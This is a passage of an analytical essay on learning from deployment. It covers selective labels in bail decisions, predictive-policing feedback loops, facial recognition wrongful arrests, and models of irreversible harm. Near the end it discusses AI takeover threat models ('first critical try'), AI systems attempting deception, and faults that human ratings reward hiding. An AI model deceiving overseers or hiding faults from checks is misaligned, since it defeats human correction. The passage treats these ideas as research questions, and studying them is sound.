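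Researchers can fill part of the gap because some judges are more lenient than others. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, describes a way to do this called contraction. It requires courts to assign cases more or less at random, so that each judge sees a similar mix of defendants. Suppose two judges each see 100 defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, and the strict judge releases 70, of whom 10 later miss court or offend. Researchers take the lenient judge's 90, whose later conduct is on record, and have the algorithm pick the 20 riskiest to detain. This leaves 70, as many as the strict judge released. If only seven of them missed court or offended, the algorithm did better than the strict judge at the same rate of detention.

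Contraction doesn't assume that a detained person would have behaved like a released person with the same file. That assumption could be wrong because the judge may have noticed something that the file leaves out, such as a threat made in the courtroom. But we still don't know how the ten people whom the lenient judge detained would have behaved if released. The method can show whom else an algorithm should detain, but not which of the people whom every judge detains could safely have been released.

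In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues compared an algorithm with judges in New York City, using the random assignment of cases to judges to deal with the missing outcomes of detained defendants. In a simulation on past cases, the algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced the number jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court, the risk that New York law told judges to consider. The second figure suggests that judges had detained many people needlessly, which no court record had shown. However, both figures depend partly on estimates of how detained people would have behaved if released.

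The method also depends on judges continuing to disagree. If every court followed the same score, there would be no lenient judges to supply the missing outcomes, and researchers could not check the next version this way.

Even the recorded outcomes are imperfect. A court usually learns of a new crime only if the police make an arrest, so a defendant in a heavily patrolled area will look more dangerous than one who behaves the same way elsewhere. This is one form of label bias. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* disputes the common view that more data can only help an algorithm.

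### How patrols produce their own evidence

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to suggest where police should patrol next. Patrols find crime only where they go, and what they find becomes the data for the next prediction.

Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime. The police have 60 past records from district A and 40 from district B, perhaps because they used to patrol A more. Each month, forecasting software sends the patrol to the district with more records, and the patrol finds ten offences wherever it goes. After one month the totals are 70 and 40, so the patrol returns to A. After a year they are 180 and 40, and A's share of the records has risen from 60% to 82%. After three years it is 91%. A commander who checks the forecasts will see that the patrol found crime where the software sent it in all 36 months.

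If the software instead divided patrols in proportion to past records, A would produce six of every ten new records and the split would stay at 60 to 40. The error would not grow, but more data would never correct it.

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, simulated this process in Oakland, California. They used the published algorithm of PredPol, a product that Los Angeles and other American cities had bought. The algorithm temporarily raises the predicted crime rate near each recorded incident. They gave it the city's records of drug crime and compared its predictions with drug use estimated from a national health survey. The algorithm would have repeatedly sent police to the same neighbourhoods and targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the survey suggested similar drug use in both groups.

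According to The Markup (2021), PredPol defends its algorithm by saying that it uses no data on race, but location can carry much of the same information. A better objection to Lum and Isaac's study is that it did not examine predictions that any police force had used. Few outsiders could do so, because the companies had not published their data. Drug crime is also an unusually hard test for the algorithm, because police discover much of it themselves, whereas victims report most burglaries.

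*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the loop as an urn containing balls of two colours, one for each district's records. Each day, a ball is drawn at random and returned to the urn, and the patrol goes to the district of that colour. If the patrol finds a crime, another ball of the same colour is added. When the districts have equal crime, A's long-run share of the balls is a random draw from a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of balls. If the urn starts with 60 balls for A and 40 for the other district, A's share will probably settle between 50% and 70%. If it starts with three and two, the share could settle almost anywhere between 19% and 93%. The true crime rate does not affect the result in either case.

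When crime differs even slightly between districts, the urn exaggerates the difference. If a patrol has a 10% chance of finding crime in one district and 11% in the other, all the patrols eventually go to the second, though this can take a very long time. If each district starts with 100 records, then ignoring chance, the second district's share of the records reaches 60% when it has about 8,600 and 90% only when it has about 3 trillion. For districts this similar, the mathematical limit is a poor guide to any real city. Sending every patrol to the district with the most records, as in the earlier example, does far more damage.

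Larger differences take effect sooner. Ensign and colleagues took the two Oakland neighbourhoods with the most recorded drug incidents, 609 and 379, and estimated from the survey that the first should receive 56.7% of patrols. They let old records fade, as PredPol does, and simulated 1,000 days. The urn ended up sending every patrol to the first neighbourhood. A third neighbourhood, picked at random, had only seven recorded incidents, although its estimated drug crime was nearly two-thirds that of the first.

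Reports from residents weaken the loop because they don't depend on where patrols go. If they count for half the data, the formula in the same paper gives the busiest neighbourhood about 60% of patrols instead of 56.7%, a modest error. But the calculation assumes that residents everywhere report crime at its true rate, which Ensign and colleagues doubt.

Their correction is to discard records in proportion to how often police visit. Suppose A receives 90% of patrols and B 10%. The police then discard 90% of the crimes patrols discover in A and 10% of those they discover in B. If both districts have equal crime, the records kept from A amount to 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of what full patrolling would find there, and those from B to 0.1 × 0.9 = 9%, so A is no longer overrepresented in the data. In simulations of PredPol itself, predictions had varied widely from run to run. With the correction, they stayed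 close to the correct ratio, though they remained noisy. A police force could apply the correction without knowing how the software works internally. But it fails if B receives no patrols at all, because there are no patrol discoveries from B to reweight, and it may fail if police notice offences more readily in one district than in the other.

### Facial recognition trials in Britain

British police use facial recognition in two main ways. Live systems compare the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist of wanted people. Retrospective systems compare a picture from an investigation, such as a frame from a security camera, with stored photographs of people previously arrested. Mistakes in live use are usually discovered in the street, but those in retrospective searches may go unnoticed for months.

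London's Metropolitan Police first tried live facial recognition about ten years ago and began using it operationally in 2020, according to *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (Garbett, 2026), a critical history by a Green member of the London Assembly. A South Wales Police pilot led to the main British court case, in which Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged the force's use of the cameras in Cardiff on two days in December 2017 and March 2018.

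In August 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled in *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020) that the force's use of the system was unlawful. Officers had too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to put the cameras, and the force's assessment of the effects on privacy was inadequate. The force had also not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The judges did not find that the software was biased, and they rejected Bridges's argument that the intrusion on him outweighed the benefits.

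The judgment describes a gap in the data that resembles selective labels. To protect privacy, the system almost immediately deleted the faces of people who triggered no alert. The force could count the Black and white people among the false alerts but not among everyone scanned, so it could not compare error rates. The manufacturer also kept details of its training data secret. It took a challenge by a member of the public, and more than two and a half years, to establish that the force had not checked for bias. The Metropolitan and South Wales forces later asked the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's centre for measurement science, to test their live algorithm, which it did in 2023.

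Police use of live facial recognition has since spread. Thirteen forces had used it by November 2025, according to the government's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet*. The Metropolitan Police told a court that in 2025 it scanned about four million faces and made 801 arrests as a result (City AM's *Facial recognition trial at London Bridge flags children in early tests*). After a pilot with fixed cameras in Croydon, the force claimed only one false alert among almost half a million faces, but Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* points out that it had not published the full evaluation.

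The police deployment log *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* lists faces seen, alerts, incorrect alerts and arrests for each operation. Such a log cannot show how many wanted people walked past unrecognised, so a day with no alerts at the port of Holyhead could mean that nobody on the watchlist was there or that the system missed someone who was.

In February 2024, the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition system misidentified Shaun Thompson as his brother. Officers held him for about 30 minutes and threatened to arrest him when he would not give his fingerprints. Thompson knew of the error at once, and the police soon did too, yet his legal challenge lasted until April 2026, when the High Court ruled that the force's revised policy put sufficient limits on its use of the cameras. Police in Essex followed the process that iterative deployment is supposed to follow. They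 found a possible problem themselves, paused live facial recognition over concerns about accuracy and bias, changed their procedures and then said they were ready to resume, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*.

### Bias in retrospective searches

The record on retrospective searches is much worse. Police have been able to search the national database of custody photographs by face since 2013, and upgraded the system in 2021. The National Physical Laboratory tested its algorithm and found that over 99% of searches for someone in the database included that person in the results. It also found that in some circumstances the algorithm was more likely to include wrong people from certain groups. The official *Summary* (2025) does not name the groups, but the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners (APCC) said that Black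 and Asian people faced more false matches than white people.

The police knew this by 2024 and raised the similarity threshold a photograph had to reach before the system returned it. This reduced both false matches and useful ones. Investigators complained, and the National Police Chiefs' Council lowered the threshold again in November 2024, the same month it had told chief constables of the increase (Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*). As with bail, one kind of error was much easier to see. An investigator notices when a search that used to return a suspect returns nothing, but a person who wrongly appears in the results may never know.

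The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, learned of the bias about a year later. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls it disappointing that nobody had told the regulator sooner, despite its regular contact with the police and the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. The commissioners' association said there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but that this was "more by luck than design".

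In January 2026, the month after those statements, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer from Southampton, for a burglary in Milton Keynes, a city he said he had never visited. A retrospective search had matched him to the suspect. Police held him for nearly ten hours. Thames Valley Police said that its officers had themselves compared the images before the arrest, but it also told him in writing that bias in the technology may have contributed.

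The police inspectorate for England and Wales, HMICFRS, reported on these searches in November 2026 and could not establish whether the bias had led to any wrongful arrests. That uncertainty reflects gaps in the records as well as problems with the algorithm. Forces make more than 300,000 search requests a year, but they often had too little information to judge how well they used the technology. About a third of officers surveyed did not know that a match falls short of the legal standard for identification evidence. When the report came out, police were still testing a replacement algorithm, about two years after they learned of the problem.

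### Wrongful arrests in the United States

In the first widely known American case, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 over the theft of some watches and held him for about 30 hours. He could see at once that he was not the man in the picture. Detroit did not forbid arrests based on a facial recognition match alone until 2024, when it settled his lawsuit and agreed to review its cases back to 2017.

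Similar arrests continued elsewhere. In September 2023, a casino's facial recognition system in Reno, Nevada, identified Jason Killinger as a man the casino had banned. Killinger was carrying several identity documents, but an officer arrested him to check his identity by fingerprint. In January 2026 the officer testified that the arrest should never have happened. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, the officer had made similar arrests many times, possibly hundreds, and the lawsuit alleges that the police force made thousands.

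Robert Dillon's case lasted longer. In December 2023 a facial recognition search linked him to an attempt to lure a child from a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, more than 300 miles from his home. Police arrested him eight months later. Prosecutors dropped the charges more than two months after that, when his lawyer showed that he had been at work on the day of the incident. Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026) reports his lawsuit's claims that an officer photographed the security footage from a screen with his phone and that the search used these grainy pictures. According to the lawsuit, the restaurant's manager also recognised the suspect as a regular customer, and a check of number-plate cameras did not find Dillon's vehicles in the town.

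Angela Lipps of Tennessee spent six months in jail after police arrested her in July 2025 for bank thefts in North Dakota, about 1,200 miles away. She says in her lawsuit that she had never been there and that she lost her home and car while in jail (Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*).

Police in Kentucky arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the case the next year after he showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss his lawsuit and held that the constitution forbids an arrest based only on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026)). According to his complaint, the detective's department already had a rule against relying on a face recognition match alone.

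By June 2026 there were at least 15 known wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States, according to Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition*. We can't calculate an error rate from this number without a count of all the arrests that followed a search. The number is also likely to be too low. Dillon and Osorio could prove where they had been on a particular day. Someone who was home alone might have accepted a plea bargain, and the police would then have recorded the match as a success.

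### The comparison with human decisions

Defenders of these tools reply, largely correctly, that people make the same mistakes and keep no better records. Selective labels existed long before risk scores, and a judge who jails a harmless defendant learns nothing from it either. The Innocence Project, an American legal charity, counted 375 wrongful convictions overturned by DNA evidence, and mistaken eyewitnesses contributed to about 69% of them. Facial recognition software also has an advantage over witnesses because laboratories can test it on thousands of known faces before anyone relies on it.

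The New York bail study is the best evidence that an algorithm can decide better than judges, but its result doesn't apply to every tool. *Psychological AI* reports that COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts have consulted for more than a million defendants, predicts no more accurately than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. For facial recognition, the available comparisons mostly measure how much work people and software each do. According to figures in the New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026), the Metropolitan Police identified 10,431 suspects from images in a year, about 80% through people and the rest through software. These figures don't show how many of the identifications were wrong.

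Police combine the software with their own judgment, but its result influences that judgment. An officer who compares two faces after the computer has paired them already has a reason to see a likeness. Thames Valley officers looked at the images and still misidentified Choudhury, and the Reno officer trusted the match over a driving licence. Safety engineers face the same problem when a monitor has the same blind spots as the system it checks.

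The reply also doesn't show that the developer will notice and correct a risk score's mistakes, as the argument for iterative deployment requires. It shows only that a court has a good reason to adopt a score if it is better than the average judge. A bad judge affects one courtroom, and comparison with other judges can reveal the problem, but a flaw in a national database affects every police force at once and leaves no unaffected force for comparison.

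### Making errors visible

Police can recover some of the missing data by assigning some patrols at random. In the example of the two districts, suppose that they choose the district for one patrol in ten by coin toss and send the rest to A as before. A then receives 95% of patrols and B 5%. Over three years, police would find about 342 offences in A and 18 in B. Dividing each number by its district's share of patrols gives 360 for both, which is correct. The drawback is that a small number of patrols go to a different district from the one the software would have chosen.

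Random decisions are harder to justify for bail, because releasing defendants by lottery could expose other people to crime. Courts can instead assign cases to judges at random and let the judges depart from the score, which preserves the differences between judges that contraction depends on. D'Amour also describes newer statistical methods for selective labels, which their developers have tried in a real criminal justice setting.

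British forces are already supposed to audit 1% of their retrospective searches. Only two had audited the required number, though ten had audited more. Seven had no auditor, two had auditors who could not open the database, and 22 sent in incomplete returns or none at all (LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*). Even full compliance might not reveal much. If one search in 10,000 led to a wrongful arrest, there would be about 30 such arrests a year, and a random 1% sample of searches would have only a 26% chance of including any of them. Auditing the arrests that followed a match would be far more efficient, but the police would need to record which arrests those were.

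The defence has the strongest motive to find a mistake, so prosecutors should tell it that a search took place and give it the image, the other candidates and the system's known error rates. A New Jersey appeals court ordered this kind of disclosure in *State v. Arteaga* in 2023. But disclosure helps only people whom the police charge, not those, like Thompson, whom they stop and release.

Outside evaluators can look for patterns that no single defendant would see. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *A Sociotechnical Audit* (2022) gives outsiders a way to assess the ethics and legality of police facial recognition. In its November 2026 audit of the Metropolitan Police, the data regulator made three urgent recommendations, all about retrospective searches. The National Physical Laboratory found the bias, but the police decided whether to act on it and when to tell the regulator,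 so an evaluator should report to the regulator as well as to the force that pays for the test.

HMICFRS wants national requirements for data on retrospective searches by the end of 2027. To capture wrongful outcomes, each record would have to follow a case from the search to its end: the image, the threshold, the candidates, the officer's reasons for choosing one, any other evidence, and whether police arrested the person. If prosecutors later drop the charge, they should record why, with "the match was wrong" as an option. That finding should then go to every force that uses the same algorithm, including those that have had no complaint.

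## Harm that cannot be undone

The third premise of iterative deployment is that the harm done while a developer learns is limited and repairable. Better records of facial recognition searches might protect the next suspect, but they would not repair the harm to Angela Lipps, who spent six months in jail.

### Taking back a system and repairing its harm

Being able to withdraw a system is different from being able to repair the harm it caused. A hospital can switch off a dosing program within minutes but cannot revive a patient who died of an overdose. OpenAI, by contrast, could not recall GPT-2 but had seen no strong evidence of harm.

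Deaths and lasting injuries usually rise in proportion to the number of people exposed. A dosing program that kills one patient in 10,000 will kill about one person in a trial of 10,000 and about 100 if a million patients use it. A small first stage therefore means fewer deaths, although it does not make them reversible.

Lost years also rise with the number of people exposed and the time it takes to correct the mistake. If the police wrongly hold someone for six months, compensation can replace the wages but not the time, and other losses may follow, as Lipps says they did for her.

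Information is hard to withdraw once it has been published. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, list what a developer can do about a dangerous model that is already in use. It can block certain users, limit how much anyone uses the model, remove capabilities, forbid particular applications or shut the model down. They warn that these restrictions are largely unenforceable once people can download the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. A weapon recipe that one user obtains from a model and posts online is just as hard to control. It hardly matters whether the model had a hundred users or a million, because one copy can supply everyone.

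Institutions can also come to depend on a system so much that removing it would itself cause harm. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) suggests that schools may be unable to give up language models even after it becomes clear that the models harm learning. O'Brien and colleagues describe an imaginary company that lets customers send its model more requests per hour. People then build autonomous agents on the model, and some use them to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for several months while it adds safeguards, but exempts customers such as emergency services and energy firms, which need the model for essential work. The exemption is sensible because these customers are not causing the trouble. But if the model had been giving the energy firms bad advice, the company would have had to choose between leaving a faulty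 system in place and cutting off a service they relied on.

Unlike the other cases, dependence is fairly easy to prevent. An office can keep its old procedure working and its staff practised in using it, and a developer can agree with customers in advance on what they will use if the model becomes unavailable. Both precautions cost money, and cutting them becomes more tempting the longer nothing goes wrong.

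### A two-period example

A small calculation shows when these differences should change a developer's decision. A hypothetical system is good with probability 0.9 and bad with probability 0.1, and it can be used for two periods. In each period of full use, a good system brings a benefit of 10 and a bad one does harm of 60. By the end of the first period, the developer knows which kind of system it has.

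If the developer releases the system to everyone immediately, the expected value of the first period is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3. The developer then keeps a good system and withdraws a bad one. If rollback ends the harm, the expected value of the second period is 0.9 × 10 = 9, for a total of 12. If the developer could instead learn whether the system is good by studying it for one period without releasing it, the total would be 0 + 9 = 9, so immediate release is better.

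Now suppose the harm continues after rollback, as it would if the system ran factories badly and left a river poisoned. The second period of an immediate release is then worth 9 − 6 = 3, and the total falls to 6. Waiting still yields 9, so it is now the better choice, even though the odds, the benefits and the speed of learning have not changed.

A pilot in 10% of the factories yields 0.3 in the first period. In the second, the developer either extends a good system to everyone or withdraws a bad one that has done a tenth of the damage, which gives 9 − 0.6 = 8.4. The total of 8.7 is nearly as good as waiting if the developer learns during the wait whether the system is good. If the developer learns nothing by waiting, the pilot is far better, because releasing the system in the second period without that knowledge has an expected value of only 3.

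But if even the pilot can cause the full harm, the first period brings a tenth of the benefit and all of the risk, so it is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 60 = −5.1. The second period is still worth 3, so the total is −2.1.

| Choice in the first period | Rollback ends the harm | Harm persists, in proportion to use | Harm persists, and a pilot can cause all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | 12 | 6 | 6 |
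| 10% pilot | 9.3 | 8.7 | −2.1 |
| Wait and learn the truth | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Wait and learn nothing | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A pilot therefore protects people only if exposing fewer people reduces the harm. Otherwise it is the worst option, even worse than releasing the system to everyone, which carries the same risk but brings the full benefit.

Counting only two periods also favours early release. If the benefits and the persistent harm both continue for ten periods after the first, immediate release yields 33, a 10% pilot yields 84.3 and an informative wait yields 90.

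### Option value and gradual adoption

In a 1974 paper on whether to develop a natural area, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained the advantage of waiting when development cannot be undone. A planner who leaves the area alone this year can still develop it next year. If the planner expects to know more by then, keeping that option has a value that an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits omits.

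In the two-period example where harm persists, a developer who ignores the chance of learning values releasing the system now at 6 and releasing it a period later at 3, and so releases it now. A developer who waits and learns the truth can decline to release a bad system, which raises the value of waiting from 3 to 9. This increase of 6 is the option value. It favours waiting only if information arrives without the system being used and early use does damage that rollback cannot end. In the example where rollback ends the harm, a developer who releases early can still withdraw a bad system.

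Acemoglu and Lensman extend this reasoning to a whole economy. They imagine a new technology that any sector can adopt and that makes output grow faster, but that may turn out to have widespread harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If the disaster happens, each sector that has adopted the technology has some chance of being unable to switch back. Every year without a disaster makes one less likely, according to the formula

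odds of a disaster after t years = initial odds × e^(−λt)

where λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would arrive if one were coming. In their numerical example, the initial probability is 20%, the average time to a disaster is 20 years if one is coming, and half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back. The damage in a sector would be between one and five times its output. With a growth rate of 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old technology, the best path takes about 40 years to reach full adoption. With a growth rate of 3.8%, it takes almost 60.

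A better technology may need to spread more slowly, odd as that seems, for two reasons. The damage from a disaster grows with the technology's capabilities, so faster growth means a larger possible loss. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable compared with the next few years, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little.

Two assumptions are decisive in Acemoglu and Lensman's formula. One is that learning comes with time, whatever the level of adoption, and the other is that some sectors cannot switch back to the old technology. If every sector could switch back, the formula would have all of them adopt the new technology as soon as it was more productive. The assumption about learning is harder to accept. With growth of 2.6%, the formula has no sector adopt the technology for about 18 years, and only about 3% of sectors by year 20. Yet the probability of a disaster falls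 from 20% to about 9% during those first 18 years, when nobody is using the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman argue, reasonably, that people can come to recognise many misuses before a technology is in full use. It is less plausible that people would recognise them with no use at all, and Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption may help people learn.

### When only use teaches

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption. In his main model, people discover a harm only through use, and the chance of discovering it equals current use as a share of possible use. If 10% of people use a harmful system in the first period, the regulator has a 10% chance of finding out.

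When adoption is reversible, a regulator may do well to release a system early despite expecting a loss at first, because only release shows whether the system is good. If the chance of a bad system in the two-period example were 20%, full release would bring an expected loss of 4 in the first period. The regulator could then withdraw the system if it proved bad, so the expected gain in the second period would be 8, and the total would be 4.

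If the harm persists, the result depends on how optimistic the regulator was to begin with. Let s be the share of people who use the system in the first period. With the original figures and Gans's assumption about learning, the expected total is

3 + 9s − 6s²

A 10% pilot now yields only about 3.8, because it will probably miss the fault, and the developer will then release a bad system to everyone. The best share is 75%, which yields about 6.4, compared with 6 for full release. An optimistic regulator, who would otherwise release the system to everyone, should therefore hold back a little. Gans finds that a pessimistic regulator, who would otherwise refuse, may have reason to allow some use to learn from it.

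The argument for such large early stages relies on Gans's assumption that learning is proportional to the share of people exposed. For harms that strike people separately, this underestimates how much a pilot can reveal. In a population of 10 million, a 10% pilot has a million users, and a harm that strikes one person in 10,000 would strike about 100 of them. The assumption better suits harms that depend on many users acting together, such as a surge on a power grid. Accelerating the release makes sense only if a small release cannot reveal the problem and rollback would end the harm.

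In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) assume that the first users in a test add the most to the chance of learning about a harm. That chance is (n/κ)^α, where n is the number of people in the test, κ is the number that would make learning certain, and α is less than 1. If α is one half, a test with a quarter of κ people has a 50% chance of revealing the harm, and a test with a hundredth of κ has a 10% chance.

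They recommend a two-step policy. The regulator first decides whether the developer may release the system to everyone or must test it on a limited number of people, in what regulators call a sandbox. After the test, the regulator approves wider release or orders the developer to withdraw the system. Taxes on harm don't work as well in their model, because developers are more optimistic than the rest of society and so expect to pay less than they should. To correct for this, the regulator would have to know what each developer believes, and a developer could reduce its tax by pretending to be worried. Limited liability makes the problem worse, because a company cannot pay for damage that exceeds its resources.

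The policy depends on the developer being able to reverse the first release and on the system doing no further harm afterwards. Guerreiro and colleagues briefly consider an irreversible release by giving the second period no weight. The best policy then involves no testing, and the regulator allows any system whose expected benefits exceed its expected harms. Under this rule, the regulator would approve the system in the two-period example for everyone at once, because its expected value in the first period is 3. But when harm persists in proportion to use, full release yields 6 and a pilot yields 8.7. A test can therefore still be worthwhile when harm is irreversible, if it exposes fewer people to that harm.

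In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine learning by doing with learning by waiting. In their model, learning some things requires both, such as discovering a side effect that appears only after people have used a technology for long enough. They propose an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far a company can expand a technology by each date. The regulator sets each cap based on what people have learned so far. A company might be allowed to reach 10% of the market in the first year and, if the results are good, 40% in the second. The company may always expand more slowly, and it pays no tax if it stays within the limit.

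Their main result is that this policy gives society the best possible guarantee when the regulator does not know what the company knows. They assume that the company is at least as well informed as the regulator and less averse to risk than society, because it gains more from success or suffers less from failure. If such a company stays below the limit, it must have seen a reason for caution that society would share. The worst outcome is then no worse than if the regulator had controlled the technology directly. The speed limit is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to replace later.

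The decisive assumption is that nobody can ever reduce the level of the technology. This fits published weights well, but a developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it. In that case, a limit designed for irreversible technology may be needlessly slow. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how anyone would enforce them.

### Faults that iteration does not find

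In all of these models, someone can discover the truth in time to use it. John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* considers what happens if nobody does, in the context of alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Wentworth argues that humanity will probably survive if people can see and correct the faults in AI systems as they go. He concludes that the futures in which AI kills everyone are mostly ones in which this process fails, and that researchers who want to prevent this should concentrate on those futures.

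Suppose there is a 5% chance that AI systems have a dangerous fault that use can reveal, and a 5% chance that they have one that use cannot reveal until it is too late. If the first kind of fault exists, each generation of systems has a 30% chance of revealing it, so it has about a 17% chance (0.7^5) of going unnoticed for five generations. Five generations without trouble would therefore lower the total risk from 10% to about 6%. About six-sevenths of the remaining risk would come from the second kind of fault, and further generations without trouble would not reduce that part.

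Wentworth gives several reasons why a fault might stay hidden, one of which is that people may reward hiding it. He imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages, so they stop reporting errors and let the program fail silently. He thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the ones they like, has the same effect, because it removes the faults that raters notice and favours any that they consistently overlook. This is a good reason not to rely on ratings alone, but other checks may still work. OpenAI found the misuse of GPT-3 by watching how customers used it.

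People may also not know what to look for. In another of Wentworth's examples, an AI system designs a cheap fusion generator that works perfectly and spreads around the world. Nobody has asked whether someone could easily turn it into a bomb, and no amount of successful use would have prompted anyone to ask. Where people do measure something, they may measure the wrong thing. He quotes a distinction between reducing reported crimes and preventing crime. The same problem arises in predictive policing when the data come from patrols.

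His historical example is leaded petrol. It made engines run more smoothly, and its harm to people's brains appeared only after decades of widespread use, so no laboratory test could have revealed it in time. The history supports him only partly. In 1924, several workers at an American refinery died of poisoning from the lead additive, and public health scientists warned that exhaust fumes might slowly poison the public. The industry kept selling leaded petrol for another half century. The full harm was slow to appear, but the people who could have acted on the early warning had little reason to do so.

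Critics of the argument reply that feedback is a matter of degree. Fields differ in how quickly and accurately people learn of their mistakes and how often they can try again, and researchers can often restate a problem to make part of it testable. Most technical progress has come from trial and error, so work on problems that do not allow it may achieve little. If researchers can make a hidden fault partly visible, for instance by studying a model's internal workings, they gain some chance of detecting it where they had none, and later generations can improve on their methods. This is a good argument for investing in ways to find faults, but not for treating a run of successful releases as evidence about faults that those releases could not have revealed.

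### The first critical try

A more extreme worry is that some failures would leave nobody able to try again. In *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people have to align a dangerously intelligent system correctly on the "first critical try", because a misaligned one would kill everyone. He thinks ordinary science could solve the problem if it had a hundred years and unlimited attempts.

Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, ties the idea of a first critical try to the first moment, if there is one, when AI systems could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. People can survive a failure before that moment and learn from it, but afterwards they depend on the systems not trying, or on having aligned them well enough. The systems' earlier behaviour may be misleading, because a system that could not have succeeded had less reason to try.

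Paul Christiano accepts the claim about the critical try but rejects the claim that people can learn nothing from earlier ones. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he accuses Yudkowsky of switching between the two claims as if they were the same. Carlsmith similarly argues that people might catch AI systems attempting to take over and learn from that. He adds that people have sometimes done difficult things correctly the first time, such as the moon landing, which followed years of practice in less dangerous conditions that were similar enough to be informative. He recognises that the worry about AI is largely that no safe rehearsal would be similar enough.

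If each generation of systems is only slightly more capable than the last, people will have made many attempts before any system is powerful enough to defeat them, and the first attempt with such a system will closely resemble the one before it. The AI researcher Sam Marks, in a comment quoted in *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, adds that systems may start trying to deceive people before they are good at it. Developers could study and correct these clumsy deceptions.

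Continuity makes this more likely but does not guarantee it. A developer could try to enforce continuity by limiting how much each version's behaviour may differ from that of a version it considers safe. This would protect against many accidental faults. But a system that behaved identically in 999,999 situations out of a million, and disastrously in the last, would easily pass a limit on average change. A system's opportunities can also change suddenly even when the system itself changes slowly. One more connection to other computers, or one more permission, could turn a harmless tendency into a catastrophe.

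Releasing systems gradually still seems better than releasing a very powerful one without experience of earlier systems, and some people who fear a critical try agree. But they question whether gradual release will remain possible throughout. The two-period example cannot settle this, because it assumes a second period.

### Restricted release in 2026

Two developers faced a less extreme case in 2026, when they were preparing to release models with strong cyber capabilities. Such models can find flaws in software, which helps attackers exploit them and defenders repair them. In April, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its model Claude Mythos Preview. Guerreiro and colleagues describe this as an attempt to learn about the risks before wider release, as the model in their paper predicts. They recall that when they first presented the paper, people often thought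 it implausible that a company would deliberately hold back a system for this purpose.

On 1 September OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model to reach the level of cyber capability it calls Critical, as it reported in *Path to Astra*. Two days later it began giving the model to selected organisations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow, but it held back the capabilities that worried it most. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI said it would limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

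These restrictions imply that limiting the number of users is not enough to make a release safe. A random 1% of customers might include someone who wanted to attack a water company, and denying access to the other 99% would not help the people who lost their water. The pilot could cause the full harm, as in the last column of the table. Choosing trustworthy users lowers the chance of an attack in a way that reducing their number does not.

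The developers also had to judge the danger before release, because they could not wait for a serious attack to find out whether the model was useful to attackers. OpenAI's March 2025 statement had allowed for limiting some models to trusted users, so the company had foreseen this exception. It is still a large one, because the main argument for iterative deployment is that real use reveals what tests miss.

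A developer that selects its first users carefully learns less about misuse. Security firms with a reputation to protect can show how well a model finds flaws and how often it makes mistakes, but their good conduct is almost no evidence of what criminals would do with it. Before widening access, the developer needs other evidence, such as tests in which experts try to defeat the safeguards. It can also use the period of limited access to let defenders repair the flaws that the model finds. Limiting access stops working if someone steals the weights, as the early leak of Stable Diffusion, an image model, showed.

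### The cost of delay

Restricting or delaying a technology can also cause harm that cannot be undone. Gans argues that there is already good evidence of AI's benefits, especially for less experienced workers, while many of its feared harms remain uncertain. Regulation, or even the prospect of it, can discourage useful inventions. He cites a study that found a 35% fall in patents for medical implants after a possible extension of product liability law. If such inventions save lives, some people will die because the inventions arrive late.

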